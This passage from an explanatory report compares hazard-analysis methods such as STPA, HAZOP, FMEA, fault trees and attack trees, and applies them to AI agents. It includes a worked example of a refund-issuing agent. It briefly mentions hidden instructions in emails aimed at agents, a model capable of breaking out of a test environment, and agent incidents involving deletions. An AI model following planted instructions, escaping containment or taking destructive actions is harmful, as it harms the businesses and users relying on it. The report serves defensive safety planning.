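| Carbon dioxide removal at a fertilizer plant (Leveson) | Two experienced teams | Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of a real incident | STPA took less than half as long as HAZOP |
| Aircraft systems (Thomas and Van Houdt) | About 20 FAA specialists, plus experts from other agencies | Real flaws that earlier teams had missed | No figure |

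The student experiment is the only one of these with a controlled design. Each group used each method once, on a different system, and handed in one joint list each time, so the average for each method is based on three lists. Students took about a third longer with STPA than with fault trees but found nearly twice as many requirements, so they also found more per minute. Each session lasted two hours, so the groups may have been running out of time with STPA.

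Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each method's count by the total that all the methods reported, and the three averages add up to exactly 100%. That can happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if the researchers counted duplicates more than once. The second seems more likely, in which case 44% is STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, and it doesn't show what fraction of all the requirements STPA found.

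The car study gives a better idea of overlap. Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. Their own list of matches leaves 11 that only STPA found, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. Either way, each analyst missed at least a quarter of the 30 hazards. The STPA analyst gave more detailed causes, while the FMEA analyst ranked the risks, which STPA doesn't do. Because only one person used each method, we can't tell whether these differences come from the methods or the people.

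Both studies contradict the STPA handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, using far fewer resources. The students needed more time for STPA, and the car analyst who used it missed eight hazards. But the students were beginners, and the handbook's claim is about scenarios that cause accidents, while the car study counted hazards.

The fertilizer plant is the most impressive result for STPA. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions before the plant opened but missed a requirement for closing a gas valve, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing about the fire, identified its causes from information available before the plant opened. But HAZOP had already failed at this plant, so it could not have won the comparison. A fair trial would include plants where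 HAZOP had prevented an accident that STPA might have missed. Leveson invented STPA, but she reasonably objects that many other comparisons pit experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners.

The FAA's evaluation also withheld information about real events from the participants while they worked, which makes it stronger evidence than their opinions about the 737 MAX. But its key findings don't include how many flaws the participants found or missed. One of the evaluation's authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

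### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these four comparisons includes an attack tree or a kill chain, and none concerns an AI agent. The analysts studied brakes, valves and aircraft controls, which accept a limited set of commands. A coding agent can write almost any command, so an analyst can't check each one. A brake system also stays much the same for years, while a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year.

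The study by Carlucci and colleagues is closer to the subject, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the same researchers applied all three methods. They conclude that the methods complement each other, and suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. They haven't tested that order, because they ran the three in parallel.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI systems is that two analyses of the same system turn up different hazards. It appeared in both the car study and the defence project, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to brakes or vehicles. STPA's advantage in finding problems caused by interactions between parts that are each working probably carries over too, since the Replit deletion and the GPT-4o update were problems of that kind. The percentages and times don't carry over.

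### Four questions for choosing a method

Someone choosing a method can ask four questions about the system, in this order. The answers may call for more than one method.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is an adversary plausible? | Draw an attack tree | Leave out attack trees and stages, and skip to the third question |
| Is there time to act between the steps? | Use stages to plan detection | Spend the money on limits that are in place beforehand, such as permissions |
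| Does the harm need a broken part? | A fault tree may be enough | Start with STPA |
| Does somebody need a probability? | Use a fault tree or a chain of conditional probabilities, and give a range | Stop at a list of scenarios, ordered by the size of the loss |

The question about an adversary comes first because an adversary will respond to whatever the defender does. The answer is yes for any agent that reads emails or web pages from outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions. It is also yes for a test environment holding a model that is capable of breaking out, whatever the model's intentions.

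For the second question, the analyst should consider the fastest plausible route to the harm. The spies in the 2025 campaign left their targets hours to respond, while the PocketOS deletion left only seconds. A company could face both and need both kinds of defence.

The third question matters because STPA gives an analyst more help than a fault tree in thinking of causes that involve no broken part.

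A probability is worth estimating if a decision depends on it, such as when an insurer sets a price or a company has promised to stay below a threshold. If nobody can estimate the inputs, saying so is better than multiplying guesses.

### Combining the methods

Most companies that deploy agents will answer yes to the first question and no to the third. For them, it makes sense to use STPA to find hazards, trees to examine the worst ones, and a staged attack model to plan how to detect attacks. Engineers already combine STPA with fault trees for digital controls in nuclear power plants.

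In an invented example, an agent answers customers' emails for an online shop and can issue refunds. The STPA identifies an unsafe control action in which the agent pays a refund twice. This can happen without a broken part or an attack, when the payment system's confirmation arrives late and the agent assumes that the first attempt failed.

The analyst then draws a fault tree for double refunds. Confirmation is late for 2% of refunds, the agent tries again in half of those cases, and nothing checks for duplicates. In a month with 10,000 refunds averaging $50, the shop loses:

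10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 = $5,000

A check that catches 95% of duplicates would cut the loss to $250 a month, so the shop can work out what the check is worth.

An attack tree covers customers who want money they aren't owed. They could hide instructions in an email or claim that a parcel never arrived. The false claim is easier, and a filter for hidden instructions wouldn't stop it. The tree might also show that customers can cause the late confirmations on purpose. The 2% in the fault tree would then be too low, and the analyst would have to recalculate the loss.

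Stages are useful against organised fraud, which takes time, but would not help with the double refunds. A fraud gang might open accounts, test the agent with a small claim, repeat the claim from other accounts and then move the money. The shop could watch for several new accounts that share a bank card, and hold their refunds until a person has checked them.

### Costs

The defence project gives a rough idea of how long careful work takes. The contractors spent 344 and 350 hours on their first hazard lists, safety criteria and initial safety cases, and another 165 and 200 hours setting up their hazard records. For each contractor, that is about three months of one person's time for a medium-sized piece of equipment. Google's part-time STPA pilot, which Mylius describes, probably took somewhat longer.

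STPA can also call for expertise. Thomas and Van Houdt advise that the team include a facilitator, a role that typically requires years of experience leading large projects. But the student groups produced their lists after only a one-hour lecture and two hours of training in each method. A small company could similarly start with little training, by spending an afternoon analyzing the agent's most dangerous permission.

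A team may also do better to pay for two modest analyses by different people than for one long one, because each analyst in the car study missed so much. It should keep some money for later, because a new model or permission can make parts of the analysis wrong.

### Signs of the wrong method

Each method tends to go wrong in a recognisable way:

- In a table of stages, several rows are empty and ordinary work fills the others.
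- In an attack tree, the cheapest attack is to let an honest user carry on as usual.
- In a fault tree, a basic event such as "the model misbehaves" only repeats the event at the top, or the analysts can't agree on when an event has happened.
- In an STPA, the list of scenarios keeps growing but no engineer has changed the design because of it.

The last sign can also mean that the team chose the right method and used it badly. *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of an STPA project that wasn't producing the expected results. The auditors interviewed the people involved and compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA. They found clear gaps in how the team had done the analysis and recommended ways to recover. A manager should check for similar gaps before paying for a different method.

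Analysts should also be willing to discard scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues dropped one of their early scenarios because the company's existing controls made it unrealistic, and another because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. If a team keeps every scenario it thinks of, its manager should ask how it decides which ones are realistic.
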